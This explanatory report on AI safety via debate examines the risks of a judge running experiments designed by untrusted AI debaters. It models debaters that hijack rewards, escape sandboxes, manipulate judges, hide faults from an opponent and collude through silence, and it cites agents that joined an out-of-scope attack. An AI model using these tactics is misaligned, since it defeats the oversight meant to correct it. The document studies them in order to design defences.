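# Safely running experiments designed by untrusted AI debaters

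## Why would a judge run an experiment that an AI debater designed?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who check their work. Two AI systems, the debaters, answer a question and argue over their answers in front of a judge, who is a human or a model trained to imitate one. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the debater that won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks too complicated for a human to grade directly.

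Most writing on debate is about arguments, but some disagreements depend on facts that arguing can't settle and that have to be checked. One of the debaters may be able to write a program or a laboratory protocol whose outcome would decide the point. The judge then has a good reason to run an experiment that a possibly dishonest system designed. The cautious approach is to treat the debater as untrusted, which means acting as if it may be trying to cause harm, whether or not it is.

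### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may state the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum (one player's gain is exactly the other's loss), so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

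After training, a user can stop at step 2 and simply take the answer.

All of this depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend a false statement against an equally skilled opponent who wins by finding the flaw. Irving and colleagues said that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and their own test was small. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge, a neural network, saw only the six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to its false digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time if it did not.

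A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. In the 2018 paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. They don't discuss other considerations, such as the beaches. The debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind. A debater that abandons its argument and switches to Hawaii loses.

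*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in late 2019, gives a more exact example of this narrowing, in a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. One side claims nine and the other eight. They then disagree about the number of primes up to 10 (five or four), and then about the number from 6 to 10 (two or one). The judge now has only five numbers to test, and 7 is the only prime among them. Each round roughly halves the range in dispute, so thirty rounds are enough to narrow about a billion numbers to one.

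The leaf claim is the last and smallest claim in a debate, and the judge must check it directly. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, each debater supports its position with a few short claims, the opponent objects, and one contested objection becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the final round wins the whole debate. This is efficient, but a debater who can manipulate how the judge checks one small claim can win the whole debate.

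### When argument runs out

Debate needs some evidence that the debaters cannot lie about. A judge can check whether a number is prime by thinking, but as Irving and colleagues pointed out, nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the result is never revealed. In the digit game, the debaters could choose a misleading pixel, but they could not misreport its value.

Later experiments kept this arrangement and replaced the pixels with text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts that early work on debate between language models concentrated on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The debaters had the whole passage, and the judge saw only short quotations that the experimenters' system had verified. Checking a quotation against a passage, or a pixel against an image, is an experiment in the broad sense of an action taken to learn a fact for the debate.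 It is about as safe as an experiment can be, because it only requires reading a file, which changes nothing.

Researchers have mostly avoided the harder cases. Barnes and colleagues took their questions from a book of physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. They wanted questions that a debater could answer by understanding the problem. One question, about the odd behaviour of a slinky, was difficult because definitive videos showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation of why. They decided to avoid such questions, and said that they did not expect or require debate to work when a debater has only empirical evidence to offer. This was a sensible choice for research on argument, but it excluded the questions for which a judge would most want an experiment.

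Debate theory does allow for facts from outside the debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives both the debaters and the judge access to an oracle, a black box that answers any query in a single step. The oracle represents human judgement and other outside feedback, such as search results, camera and sensor readings, and the outputs of other software. The debaters mostly predict what the oracle would answer, and only the judge's queries require real human effort. Under certain assumptions, the judge needs a fixed number of queries however long the computation is, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also aims to keep the number small. But an oracle is a simplified model of an experiment, because it does nothing except answer, whereas a real program uses a real computer while it produces its answer.

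### Two examples

Two invented disputes will make the roles concrete.

In the code example, the debaters disagree about whether a change in training halves the rate at which a model cheats on tests, for instance by writing software that passes the checks without doing the job. Their argument has narrowed to a leaf claim about the cheating rates before and after the change. Nobody can deduce these rates, so somebody has to run both versions of the model on the same tasks and count how often each one cheats. One debater offers a program that does this. Buhl and colleagues (2025) consider a similar setting in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, where an AI research agent inside an AI company might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. They ask whether debate training could make such an agent honest enough to rely on.

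In the laboratory example, the debaters disagree about whether a harmless enzyme, such as one intended for washing powder, stays active at 50 °C. One of them writes a protocol for warming the enzyme, adding a substance that changes colour when the enzyme acts on it, and measuring the colour.

The executor is the trusted person, program or laboratory that runs the experiment and reports what happened. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it.

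| | Code example | Laboratory example |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | One debater, which writes the program | One debater, which writes the protocol |
| Who approves | The judge, after hearing the other debater's objections | The judge, on the advice of the laboratory's safety staff |
| Who runs it | A trusted program, which starts the code in a sandbox | Technicians at a laboratory that neither debater controls |
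| Who reads the result | The judge, from the executor's report of the two rates | The judge, from the laboratory's report of the colour readings |

The proposer appears only in the first row, but its choices affect all the others. It decided which tasks the two models face and what counts as cheating, and it decided how long the enzyme stays warm.

### The formal version

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) includes experiments in its definition of the debate game. The model begins with a debate environment, the part that a designer generally cannot change. The environment contains a set of possible worlds with a prior probability for each, a set of questions, a set of answers, a measure of how far each answer is from the truth in a given world, and a set of experiments. An experiment *e* is a function that takes the actual world *w* and returns a set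 of worlds *e*(*w*). After running it, the judge knows that the actual world is in that set.

Suppose there are only three possible worlds for the enzyme. At 50 °C, it keeps working for a day in the first, fades within an hour in the second, and fails within a minute in the third. A measurement after five minutes separates the third world from the other two but doesn't separate those two from each other, so in both of them *e*(*w*) is the set {lasts a day, fades within an hour}. A measurement the next morning separates the first world from the other two. If the question is whether the enzyme survives a whole day's use, and it actually fades within an hour, a debater defending "yes" would much rather have the five-minute test. That test is harmless and its reading is accurate, but it cannot show that "yes" is false.

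Chance draws a world *w*, and both debaters see it along with the question. They choose answers simultaneously, then argue in turn until a stopping condition ends the dialogue. The experiment-selection policy *E* then takes the whole dialogue *t* and returns one experiment, *e* = *E*(*t*). The first debater receives a reward *u*₁(*t*, *e*(*w*)) between −1 and 1, which depends on both the dialogue and the experiment's result, *e*(*w*). The second receives the negative of that reward. The answer of the debater with the higher reward becomes the outcome of the debate, and its distance from the truth is the debate's error.

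Debaters don't design experiments in this definition. The policy picks one from those already in the environment. But the policy takes the dialogue as input, and the dialogue can contain a debater's proposal. If the policy is to run whatever the debater asked for, the debater effectively chooses the experiment. The policy's designer can therefore use it to guard against dishonest proposals, for example by having it accept only some kinds of request.

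The model also assumes that the debaters know the actual world, and therefore how every experiment would come out, so only the judge learns anything from running one. This is an idealisation, and Kovařík and Carey list debaters with imperfect information among the natural extensions. A debater in the code example may have only a good guess about the two cheating rates, so it takes some risk that a test it proposes will go against it.

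The possibility of an experiment can deter a debater from lying before anyone runs it. In a simpler version of the game, which Kovařík and Carey call feature debate, a world is a long list of numbers and each argument reveals one of them. The judge can verify any of these numbers, but only one per debate. They argue that even this makes lying about a number a bad move, because the opponent can point to the lie and the judge can then test and penalise it. This argument works only if the test is reliable and running it adds no safety risk. They also briefly allow for an extension in which experiments bypass the debate and set the rewards directly.

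### Three routes to harm

An experiment from an untrusted debater can go wrong in three ways.

- **Escape from containment:** the program gets out of its sandbox, or the material out of its vessel, and affects things that the judge never agreed to expose.
- **Harm done by the test itself:** the experiment stays where it should and runs exactly as written, but what is written does damage, as when a protocol overheats a sealed container.
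- **Manipulation of the judge or executor:** the result, or the text that arrives with it, leads whoever reads it to a false belief or a harmful action.

Irving and colleagues identified versions of the first and the last in ordinary debate, without experiments. A strong, misaligned debater might talk a human into doing something dangerous, or hack the software that runs the debate so that both debaters win forever and the game is no longer zero-sum. Their main defence was the opponent, who can win by pointing out the attempt. Against manipulation, they also suggested keeping statements so short that no single one could do much. Both defences are harder to apply to experiments. A useful program may run to thousands of lines, and its output may be longer still. The opponent can object to the design beforehand, but if it misses the trick, the harm may be done before anyone has another turn.

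A debater can also manipulate the judge without making a false statement. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of debate in which a debater makes many numerical claims, each of which only has to be accurate to within a tolerance. The debater can use this slack to pass the judge information about an unrelated matter while still winning. Each round may leak very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The result is a proof about the model, and the paper does not include experiments with debaters trained to do this. A debater that can choose among several acceptable experiments seems to have the same kind of slack, and probably more of it.

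### Has anyone tried it?

Searches of research preprints up to autumn 2026 found no study of debate as an AI safety method in which competing debaters proposed experiments and someone then ran them. Unpublished work may well exist.

Recent debate studies are related to this problem but don't test it directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticise it before a weaker judge. On code, the critic could offer an input on which the proposed program would fail. Running the program on that input would be a small experiment, but the judge worked only from the transcript. Compared with hearing the proposer alone, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic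 was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to verify. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judge tended to treat the criticism as testimony. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covered scientific and technological discoveries and involved 507 people, but it examined how judges with prior beliefs respond to debate.

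The closest match is AutoCog, a psychology system described in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter et al., 2026). In AutoCog, two language-model agents defend rival theories of how people make choices. In each cycle, each agent proposes an experiment on which its own theory should beat the other, and a way to score it. Software simulates what each theory predicts and accepts a proposal only if 25 participants would be enough to tell the predictions apart. The system then recruits 25 people online for each experiment, pays them US$0.80 for six to eight minutes, and passes the scores to another language-model agent, which decides which theory to keep, revise or replace.

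In one run of five cycles, with ten experiments and 250 participants, the best theory's squared error in predicting people's choices fell from 0.093 to 0.0097. A second run produced a new theory that a given advantage counts for less when the values involved are already high. A preregistered study with new participants supported this theory, although one of its three predictions passed only narrowly.

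So rival AI systems can design informative experiments to test each other's claims. But the study provides less evidence about safety than it seems to. The same underlying model played every role, and nobody trained the agents to win at any cost. More importantly, the researchers had fixed nearly everything in advance. Every experiment asked people to choose between two fictitious products on the basis of expert ratings, with at most 100 trials, and the agents could vary only the number of experts, their stated accuracy, the rating scale and the pairs of products. Software rejected anything outside those bounds. The worst a malicious agent could have proposed was a tedious or uninformative experiment. An uninformative one might still have been run, because AutoCog ran the last proposal when none passed the simulation check.

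Other systems share parts of this arrangement. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026), agents for competing theories proposed experiments and the system ran whichever one was expected to be most informative, a working example of a selection policy. The participants were simulated, so the experiments carried no physical risk. The system always found the true theory when the data were clean, but it could not recover one of the three theories once more than a tenth of the responses were random. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) convenes panels of agents with opposing roles before and after its experiments, but another agent merges their views instead of picking a winner. The agents in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) did take physical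 measurements, but they were collaborators, and the supervising agent rejected one design because ordinary interpolation could have predicted the results, not because the experiment was harmful.

There is also some evidence against choosing an experiment only by where the debaters disagree. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) asked two AI agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, to find an equation for data with a narrow peak in a region that nobody had yet measured. Both agents looked in that region less often than random search would have. The one that more closely followed the usual advice, to measure where the candidate equations disagree, missed the peak in every trial because all of its candidates agreed there. Similarly, if two debaters shared a mistake, a well-run experiment chosen this way would only show the judge which of their two wrong answers was better.

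## What changes in a debate when an experiment can do harm?

In Kovařík and Carey's model, an ordinary experiment only gives the judge information, which the rules of the debate then turn into rewards. Their list of possible extensions includes "dangerous experiments", which can have harmful side effects. A dangerous experiment sometimes just returns information, but sometimes it directly sets each debater's reward and a utility for the judge.

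Formally, a dangerous experiment is a function *e*: *W* → 2^*W* ∪ [−∞, ∞]³, where *W* is the set of possible worlds. An ordinary experiment can return only a set of worlds (an element of 2^*W*). A dangerous one can instead return three numbers of any size, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*_judge. Kovařík and Carey describe this extension in two sentences and prove nothing about it, so most of what follows is this report's own reasoning about its consequences.

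When an experiment can do harm, the debaters' rewards no longer have to stay between −1 and 1 or add up to zero. In an ordinary debate, the worst outcome for the judge is adopting a very wrong answer, but an experiment that sets *u*_judge directly can do the judge any amount of harm even if the correct answer wins.

In the code example, the program that should compare two cheating rates might instead alter the record of who won the debate, which would set the debaters' rewards, *u*₁ and *u*₂. In the laboratory example, an overheated container might injure a technician, which would lower *u*_judge but leave *u*₁ and *u*₂ unchanged.

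The same experiment can be safe in one world and dangerous in another, because its output depends on *w*, the actual world. A hostile program does no harm if the sandbox is sound, but it may escape if the sandbox has a flaw. The debaters in the basic model know which case they are in, but a real debater would probably have to estimate the chance that an attack will work.

### Why honest play stops being optimal

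The usual case for honesty models debate as a two-player zero-sum game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only its own. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a given player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. A debater choosing an answer can therefore treat the argument that will follow as one number, its expected payoff if both sides argue as well as possible. The choice of answers then reduces to a table of these numbers. If true answers do better than false ones in the table, a debater that maximises its reward will choose a true answer.

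This reasoning fails when an experiment can set the rewards. If the two rewards no longer have to add up to zero, different equilibria can give different rewards, so the debater can't summarise the argument with a single value. A successful hijack (an experiment that takes control of the rewards) could also give a debater the same reward whether it defends the truth or a lie.

The option to hijack a debate reduces the advantage of honesty. Suppose that, against an honest opponent, an honest debater expects an average reward of 0 and a liar expects −1, so honesty has an advantage of 1. Now give both the option of a hijack that works with probability *p* and gives a reward of *R*. The honest debater expects *pR*, and the liar expects *pR* − (1 − *p*), so the advantage falls to 1 − *p*. A true answer still helps whenever the hijack fails, but the advantage disappears as *p* approaches 1.

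However, honest conduct also means proposing only genuine tests, and this may stop maximizing a debater's reward much sooner. Let *v* be the reward a debater expects without a hijack, and suppose a failed attempt goes unnoticed. Trying the hijack then adds *p*(*R* − *v*) to its expected reward. If *R* is 1, this is 2*p* for a debater sure to lose, *p* for one with an even chance, and nothing for one sure to win. If *R* is greater than 1, even an honest debater that is certain to win does better by trying.

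### A losing debater has little to lose

Irving and colleagues noted a related problem in ordinary debate. They expected a losing debater to seek variance, much as a Go player who is behind may start a large fight. The fight lowers the player's expected score, but it is rational because it raises the chance of winning, which is all that counts. A debater can raise variance by searching for a subtle argument that might turn out to matter, which can be useful, but also by misleading the judge. Kovařík and Carey similarly warned that a losing debater might complicate the debate on purpose.

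A dangerous experiment gives the losing debater another gamble. The following calculation is an invented illustration and does not come from either paper. Suppose a debater is sure to lose, so it will receive −1. It can propose an experiment that hijacks its reward with probability *p*. Success pays +1, and failure leaves it with −1. Its expected payoff is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

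This is better than −1 for every *p* above 0. Even a one-in-a-million chance is worth taking.

Now suppose that the opponent exposes the plan with probability *d* before anyone runs the experiment, and that the proposer then pays a penalty *K*. With probability 1 − *d* the experiment goes ahead as before. The proposer's expected payoff becomes

−*dK* + (1 − *d*)(2*p* − 1).

The penalty deters the proposer only if this is less than −1. Rearranging gives *dK* > *d* + 2*p*(1 − *d*), and dividing by *d* gives

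*K* > 1 + 2*p*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

*K* must therefore be greater than 1 whenever an attempt has any chance of succeeding and any chance of going undetected. But under the ordinary rules, a debater can lose at most 1. If the only penalty for being caught is losing the debate, a debater that is already losing risks nothing by trying.

| Chance that the hijack works, *p* | Chance of exposure, *d* | Penalty needed to deter it |
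|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | *K* above 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | *K* above 2.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | *K* above 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | *K* above 10 |

The penalty for attempting a hijack only needs to be slightly worse than losing the debate if the hijack is unlikely to succeed and the inspector is good, but it needs to be ten times as large as an ordinary loss if the hijack has a good chance and the inspector is poor.

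In training, the designer can make the penalty as large as they like, but a large penalty can also deter honest debaters, because judges sometimes punish the wrong debater. Suppose an honest debater has an even chance of winning without a test, so its expected reward is 0. Its test would prove it right and earn +1, but with probability *f* the judge wrongly decides that the test is an attack and imposes the penalty *K*. The debater gains by proposing the test only if (1 − *f*) − *fK* is greater than 0, so *K* must be less than (1 − *f*)/*f*. If the judge makes this mistake 10% of the time, *K* must be below 9. Deterring the attacker requires *K* above 10 (last row of the table), so no penalty would both deter the attacker and leave the honest debater willing to propose its test. Halving the judge's error rate to 5% raises the limit to 19, and a penalty between 10 and 19 then does both.

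Irving and colleagues also suggested reducing gambling by replacing win-or-lose decisions with graded scores between −1 and 1. Suppose a debater that narrowly loses would score −0.2, but one caught in a failed hijack would score −1. The hijack is then worth trying only if 2*p* − 1 is greater than −0.2, so *p* has to be above 0.4. This is a big improvement on win-or-lose decisions, under which a losing debater would gamble at any *p* above 0. But it works only if someone notices the failed attempt, because otherwise the debater still scores −0.2 and loses nothing by trying. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that grading also requires more information from the judge.

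Irving and colleagues also considered using a new pair of agents for each step of the debate and scoring each pair separately, so that a later agent has no reason to defend an earlier one's lie. In a debate with experiments, the agent that proposes the test would not already be losing because of earlier mistakes. But the judge would have to score individual statements. They compared this to asking an amateur to identify the mistakes in a Go game, which is much harder than saying who won.

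### When both debaters can win

So far, the opponent has had an incentive to expose an attack. If a successful hijack gives the proposer +1 and the opponent −1, the opponent loses by staying silent and gains a bounty by exposing the attack. To keep the game zero-sum, this bounty should equal the proposer's penalty, *K*.

But a program that can rewrite one debater's reward can probably rewrite the other's too. Let a successful hijack pay the opponent *u*. If the opponent notices the plan and stays silent, it receives *u* with probability *p*. With probability 1 − *p* the hijack fails, the proposer loses as expected, and the opponent receives its ordinary reward of 1. The opponent therefore prefers silence if

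*pu* + (1 − *p*) > *K*.

If the hijack only gives the opponent an ordinary win, *u* is 1 and the left side is 1, so any bounty above 1 is enough. But for any bounty that the designer fixes in advance, silence is the better strategy once *u* is greater than (*K* − 1 + *p*)/*p*. This threshold is 3 when *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 1.02, and 19 when *p* = 0.5 and *K* = 10. The extended model sets no upper limit on *u*, so no fixed bounty works for every *u*.

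The main concern about hacked code in the 2018 paper was that both debaters might win forever, which can make *u* large even if each win is worth only 1. Suppose the debaters care about future debates but value each one at 99% of the one before. Winning this debate and every later one is then worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. With *p* = 0.5, silence is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 = 50.5, so the bounty would have to be above 50.5.

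This example also suggests a safeguard: training debaters to care only about the current debate. Irving and colleagues pointed out that remembering past debates does not change optimal play in a zero-sum game, because a debater can do at least as well by treating each debate separately. That argument no longer applies once a hijack can reward both sides, and each debater could stay silent now, hoping the other will do the same later. But a designer cannot easily confirm that a trained system cares only about the current debate.

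Well-meant changes to the rules can also lead to collusion. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but objected that the debaters could then agree on lies that sound consistent. Kovařík and Carey described the resulting incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me", and thought that penalising both debaters for an inconclusive debate could also create it. Penalising both whenever an experiment turns out to have been dangerous would be a similar mistake, because it would give both a reason to hide the damage.

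The proposer also doesn't need to be able to deliver what it promises. Kovařík and Carey made this point about a debater that tries to bribe or threaten the judge, who only has to believe the promise or threat. A bribed opponent likewise chooses based on the *p* and *u* it believes in, so it might stay silent even if the attack has no real chance of success.

Copies of a model may not report each other by default. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that over 90% of 533 active agents, mostly copies of one model, joined an attack on an outside company that they knew was out of scope, partly because they tended to help their peers. These agents were not opponents in a zero-sum game, as debaters are, so the incident does not show that debaters would collude.

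### Exposing the first attack in time

In section 5.8 of the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues explained why they were uneasy about relying on the opponent to expose attacks on the judge or the code. The system can be safe either because the debaters stay honest throughout training, so that nobody attacks, or because debate works well enough to correct a sudden, large defection. If safety depends only on the debaters staying honest, the system is probably unstable when something disturbs it, and debate will not correct a defection when one happens.

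They hoped that early attacks might be detectable. For example, a debater that learned to manipulate the judge might start to win every time it spoke first. But they said that detection would not protect against a "treacherous turn", in which the first successful attack frees a misaligned system from control.

With experiments, the warning could be very faint. Suppose 1% of debates end in an experiment and the losing debater attempts a hijack in all of them, with a 1% chance of success each time. In 10,000 debates there would be 100 attempts and, on average, one success. A change of one result in 10,000 would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in who wins. A penalty can't help after a success either, since the hijacker then controls the system that would impose it. By contrast, a random audit might still uncover a false factual claim later.

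In the online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, a commenter objected that, before the attack takes effect, the opponent must reliably detect the vulnerability, recognise the attempt to exploit it, and find a way to convince the judge. The chance of exposure, *d*, depends on all three steps. If each step has an 80% chance of success given the ones before it, *d* is about 0.51. If each has a 50% chance, *d* is only 0.125, and deterring a hijack with *p* = 0.5 requires a penalty above 8.

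The same commenter doubted that a change in win rates would reveal the problem. A judge with a weakness for conspiracy theories might be vulnerable only on questions about history or current events. Similarly, a hijack that relies on one software package would work only in debates whose experiments use that package.

One of the paper's three authors replied that he was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack". He called the wording of section 5.8 a compromise not far from his own view, and said that limiting debaters to short sentences helps but doesn't fix the problem.

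### The opponent as a safety inspector

The opponent's help is still useful because it may understand the proposed experiment better than any human in the laboratory, and it can warn about dangers before anyone runs it. Irving and colleagues made a similar point about large answers, where one debater can warn that its opponent's answer would have bad consequences while most of that answer stays hidden from the judge. A proposed experiment is likewise harmless, at least as an experiment, until someone carries it out.

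**Equal ability.** An inspector has to be roughly as capable as the system it inspects. Irving and colleagues warned that if one debater is too strong, it may lie in ways the other cannot refute. They proposed giving both debaters the same weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training). In the online discussion, the author who doubted this defence also said that one model will in practice be better at arguing some sides than others, so he did not think sharing weights was a large advantage. A model may also be much better at hiding a fault in a long program than at finding one.

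The proposer may also have had more time. A commenter in the same discussion observed that one debater could run a long computation before the debate and then lie about its result, because the other could not repeat the work in time. A debater could put the same effort into preparing an experiment. More encouragingly, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that whatever a dishonest debater does, its opponent can gain an advantage with only slightly more computation. So a designer might give the inspector more time than the proposer. But the theorem is about winning a zero-sum debate over an answer, and it does not guarantee that the opponent will find every harmful side effect of a program.

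Two copies of a model are likely to overlook many of the same faults, and the proposer can exploit this. It can draft an experiment, inspect the draft as its opponent would, and revise it until it finds nothing wrong. Even if the inspector catches 90% of a random sample of faults, *d* may be far below 0.9 for the faults that the proposer chooses.

Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's activations, which are the network's internal values. They thought this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". A debater that saw the other's plan to sabotage the experiment would know to object, but it might still be unable to show the judge which line of code was harmful. Activations also would not help with a hazard that the experiment's proposer did not know about.

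If debaters are successfully deterred from proposing dangerous experiments, their opponents may get worse at recognising them. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in training: both debaters become honest, they forget how to point out lies, and then one returns to lying and wins for a while. Similarly, an opponent that never sees a dangerous experiment gets no reward for recognising one. One possible remedy is to train against a pool of opponents from different stages of training, although Irving and colleagues cautioned that this does not always work. A temporary return to ordinary lying is a setback in training, but a temporary return to proposing dangerous experiments could include the first successful attack.

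A debater that checks its opponent's proposed experiments for safety may object to too many of them. In a zero-sum debate where both sides have the same information, any experiment that improves the proposer's expected reward reduces the opponent's by the same amount. The opponent therefore has a reason to object to every useful experiment, safe or not. The judge learns little from the fact that it objected and has to evaluate the opponent's reasons.

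A large bounty makes this worse. If a successful accusation earns 10, a losing opponent with a 5% chance of convincing the judge that a safe test is dangerous expects 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 = −0.45, which is better than the −1 for losing without an accusation. The judge could penalize debaters for failed accusations, but then an opponent with a real but uncertain concern might not raise it.

Kovařík and Carey's analysis of difficult questions helps explain why the judge may struggle. Some questions have the answer "yes" only if *K* separate facts are all true (this *K* is unrelated to the penalty above). An honest debater has to reveal all of them to prove "yes", while its opponent only has to avoid revealing any. "This experiment is safe" has this form, because every part of the experiment must be safe. "This experiment is dangerous" is much easier to prove, since one confirmed fault is enough,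 so it makes sense to require the accuser to name a specific fault.

Specific accusations can still waste time. In another of their examples, a dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem, and the honest one has to use a turn to reveal the equally unlikely fact that solves it. Answering a single accusation about a more complicated problem can take several turns. A debater could likewise keep raising far-fetched hazards until the judge loses patience and refuses a good test.

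The order of speaking also matters. Kovařík and Carey noted that a debater can make much bolder claims when it knows its opponent cannot reply. In their model, the judge selects an experiment after the dialogue ends, so a debater could describe a dangerous one in its last statement, when the inspector has no turn left to respond. A simple precaution is to require proposals early and let the opponent speak last about them. The judge could also hold a separate debate about whether a debater is behaving fairly, although Kovařík and Carey warned that this second debate may be harder to judge than the first.

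**Hazards that neither debater can find.** A program may trigger an unknown fault in the sandbox, or a supplier may have changed the plastic of a laboratory tube without telling anyone. Neither debater is concealing anything, so rewards for honesty and bounties for exposure have no effect. If the proposer knows only that a strange program has a small chance of causing trouble, and the opponent can find nothing specific to report, *d* is zero and no finite penalty deters the proposer.

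Debate researchers have met a similar problem with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw the opponent can't find. As Buhl and colleagues explained, in older versions of debate a debater loses if it can't identify a flaw, so a dishonest debater can use such an argument to force a draw. The newer prover-estimator method, in which the opponent assigns probabilities to the proposer's claims, is meant to make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy. An inspector could similarly say that an experiment has a 5% chance of causing harm without naming the cause. This would give the judge some warning, but the estimate would be hard to check, because a rare hazard may not appear even in many runs, and confirming it would mean running the dangerous experiment.

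## Is a low error rate enough when one bad experiment could be a disaster?

Debate training can't guarantee that no harmful experiment will ever run, because there are some hazards that neither debater can find. At best, it could limit how often one runs by keeping down the error rate ε, the fraction of a system's outputs that are wrong or harmful. Buhl and colleagues based their safety case sketch on such a limit. They argued that debate training can cap ε if the model does not deliberately underperform in training, and that further training during use can maintain the cap.

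Whether a low error rate is enough depends on how much damage one bad output can do. An error rate of one in a thousand would be very good if each mistake only wasted an hour of computer time, but far too high for a system that runs thousands of experiments, any one of which could do irreversible harm.

### Low stakes and high stakes

*Low-Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes "if we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. One requirement is that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources. If they try, people can still retrain them and change their behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

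Formally, suppose a system makes *T* decisions in a row. Let ρ be the largest difference in expected utility that any single decision can make, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. Let *k* be the latency, the number of decisions made before training catches up with the data. The goal is a total utility within O(ρ*k*√*T*) of what an aligned system would achieve, where O means "at most a constant multiple of". Because this gap grows with √*T*, a hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times the total loss, so the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. But the bound is useful only if ρ*k*, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

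Suppose the worst that a bad program can do in the code example is report false cheating rates and waste a night of computing. If developers retrain the debaters after every 100 experiments, ρ*k* is 100 nights of computing, which a large research programme could absorb. With the same debaters and error rate, the setting would be high-stakes if the program could escape and alter the training records, because a few decisions could then do a great deal of damage. ρ would include everything the program might damage afterwards, and retraining might no longer work.

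Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano described a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people in that world couldn't understand what the AI was doing, their situation could still deteriorate piece by piece.

### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in which an AI company's research agent is a slightly superhuman language model, given tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The company uses two copies of the model.

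One copy only advises developers, helping them brainstorm, set priorities and design research. It cannot run any code, so it can affect the world only by persuading people, and developers log and monitor its conversations.

The other copy runs experiments in an offline data centre. Developers send it questions and give it a fixed period, such as 12 hours, to use the machines in any way it chooses. It sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. Each period replaces one or two weeks of human work. Unlike a debater in the code example, this copy does not need an executor to approve and run each experiment.

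The company trains the model by debate before using it. During use, the company also holds a debate about every answer and action, asking, for example, whether it is the right next step, and retrains the model on the results every *k* steps. This training discourages bad actions in future, but in the basic sketch an action doesn't have to win its debate before it goes ahead.

The company also checks the final paper. It trains a "checker" version of the model on questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims and whether it is informative, then holds *n* debates about the paper and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate independently missed a false paper 10% of the time, three debates would let through only one false paper in a thousand. But if the judge can't recognise the flaw, repeating the debate won't help. More debates also reject more sound papers. With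 a 5% false-alarm rate per debate, ten independent debates would reject 40% of them. And these checks come after the experiments have run, so they can catch a false result but cannot undo physical damage or an escape.

The argument for safety rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so neither debater could do much better with a different policy.
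2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, continued training keeps the error rate from drifting past a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim needs an indirect argument, because nobody can check the system's hardest answers directly. Buhl and colleagues imagined a computation, *M*, that expands every possible argument and counterargument and has a human judge, or a simulation of one, evaluate every branch. *M* would be far too large to run. The developer would have to show that *M*'s answers are mostly true, that small errors in its inputs rarely change them, and that debate reaches nearly the same answers with much less work.

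The fourth claim matters most for dangerous experiments. Buhl and colleagues conservatively assumed that every remaining error has the worst possible effect, as if a hostile and competent system had chosen it. They defined *Z* as the smallest number of bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome. The system is safe if it cannot take *Z* bad actions within one period in the data centre.

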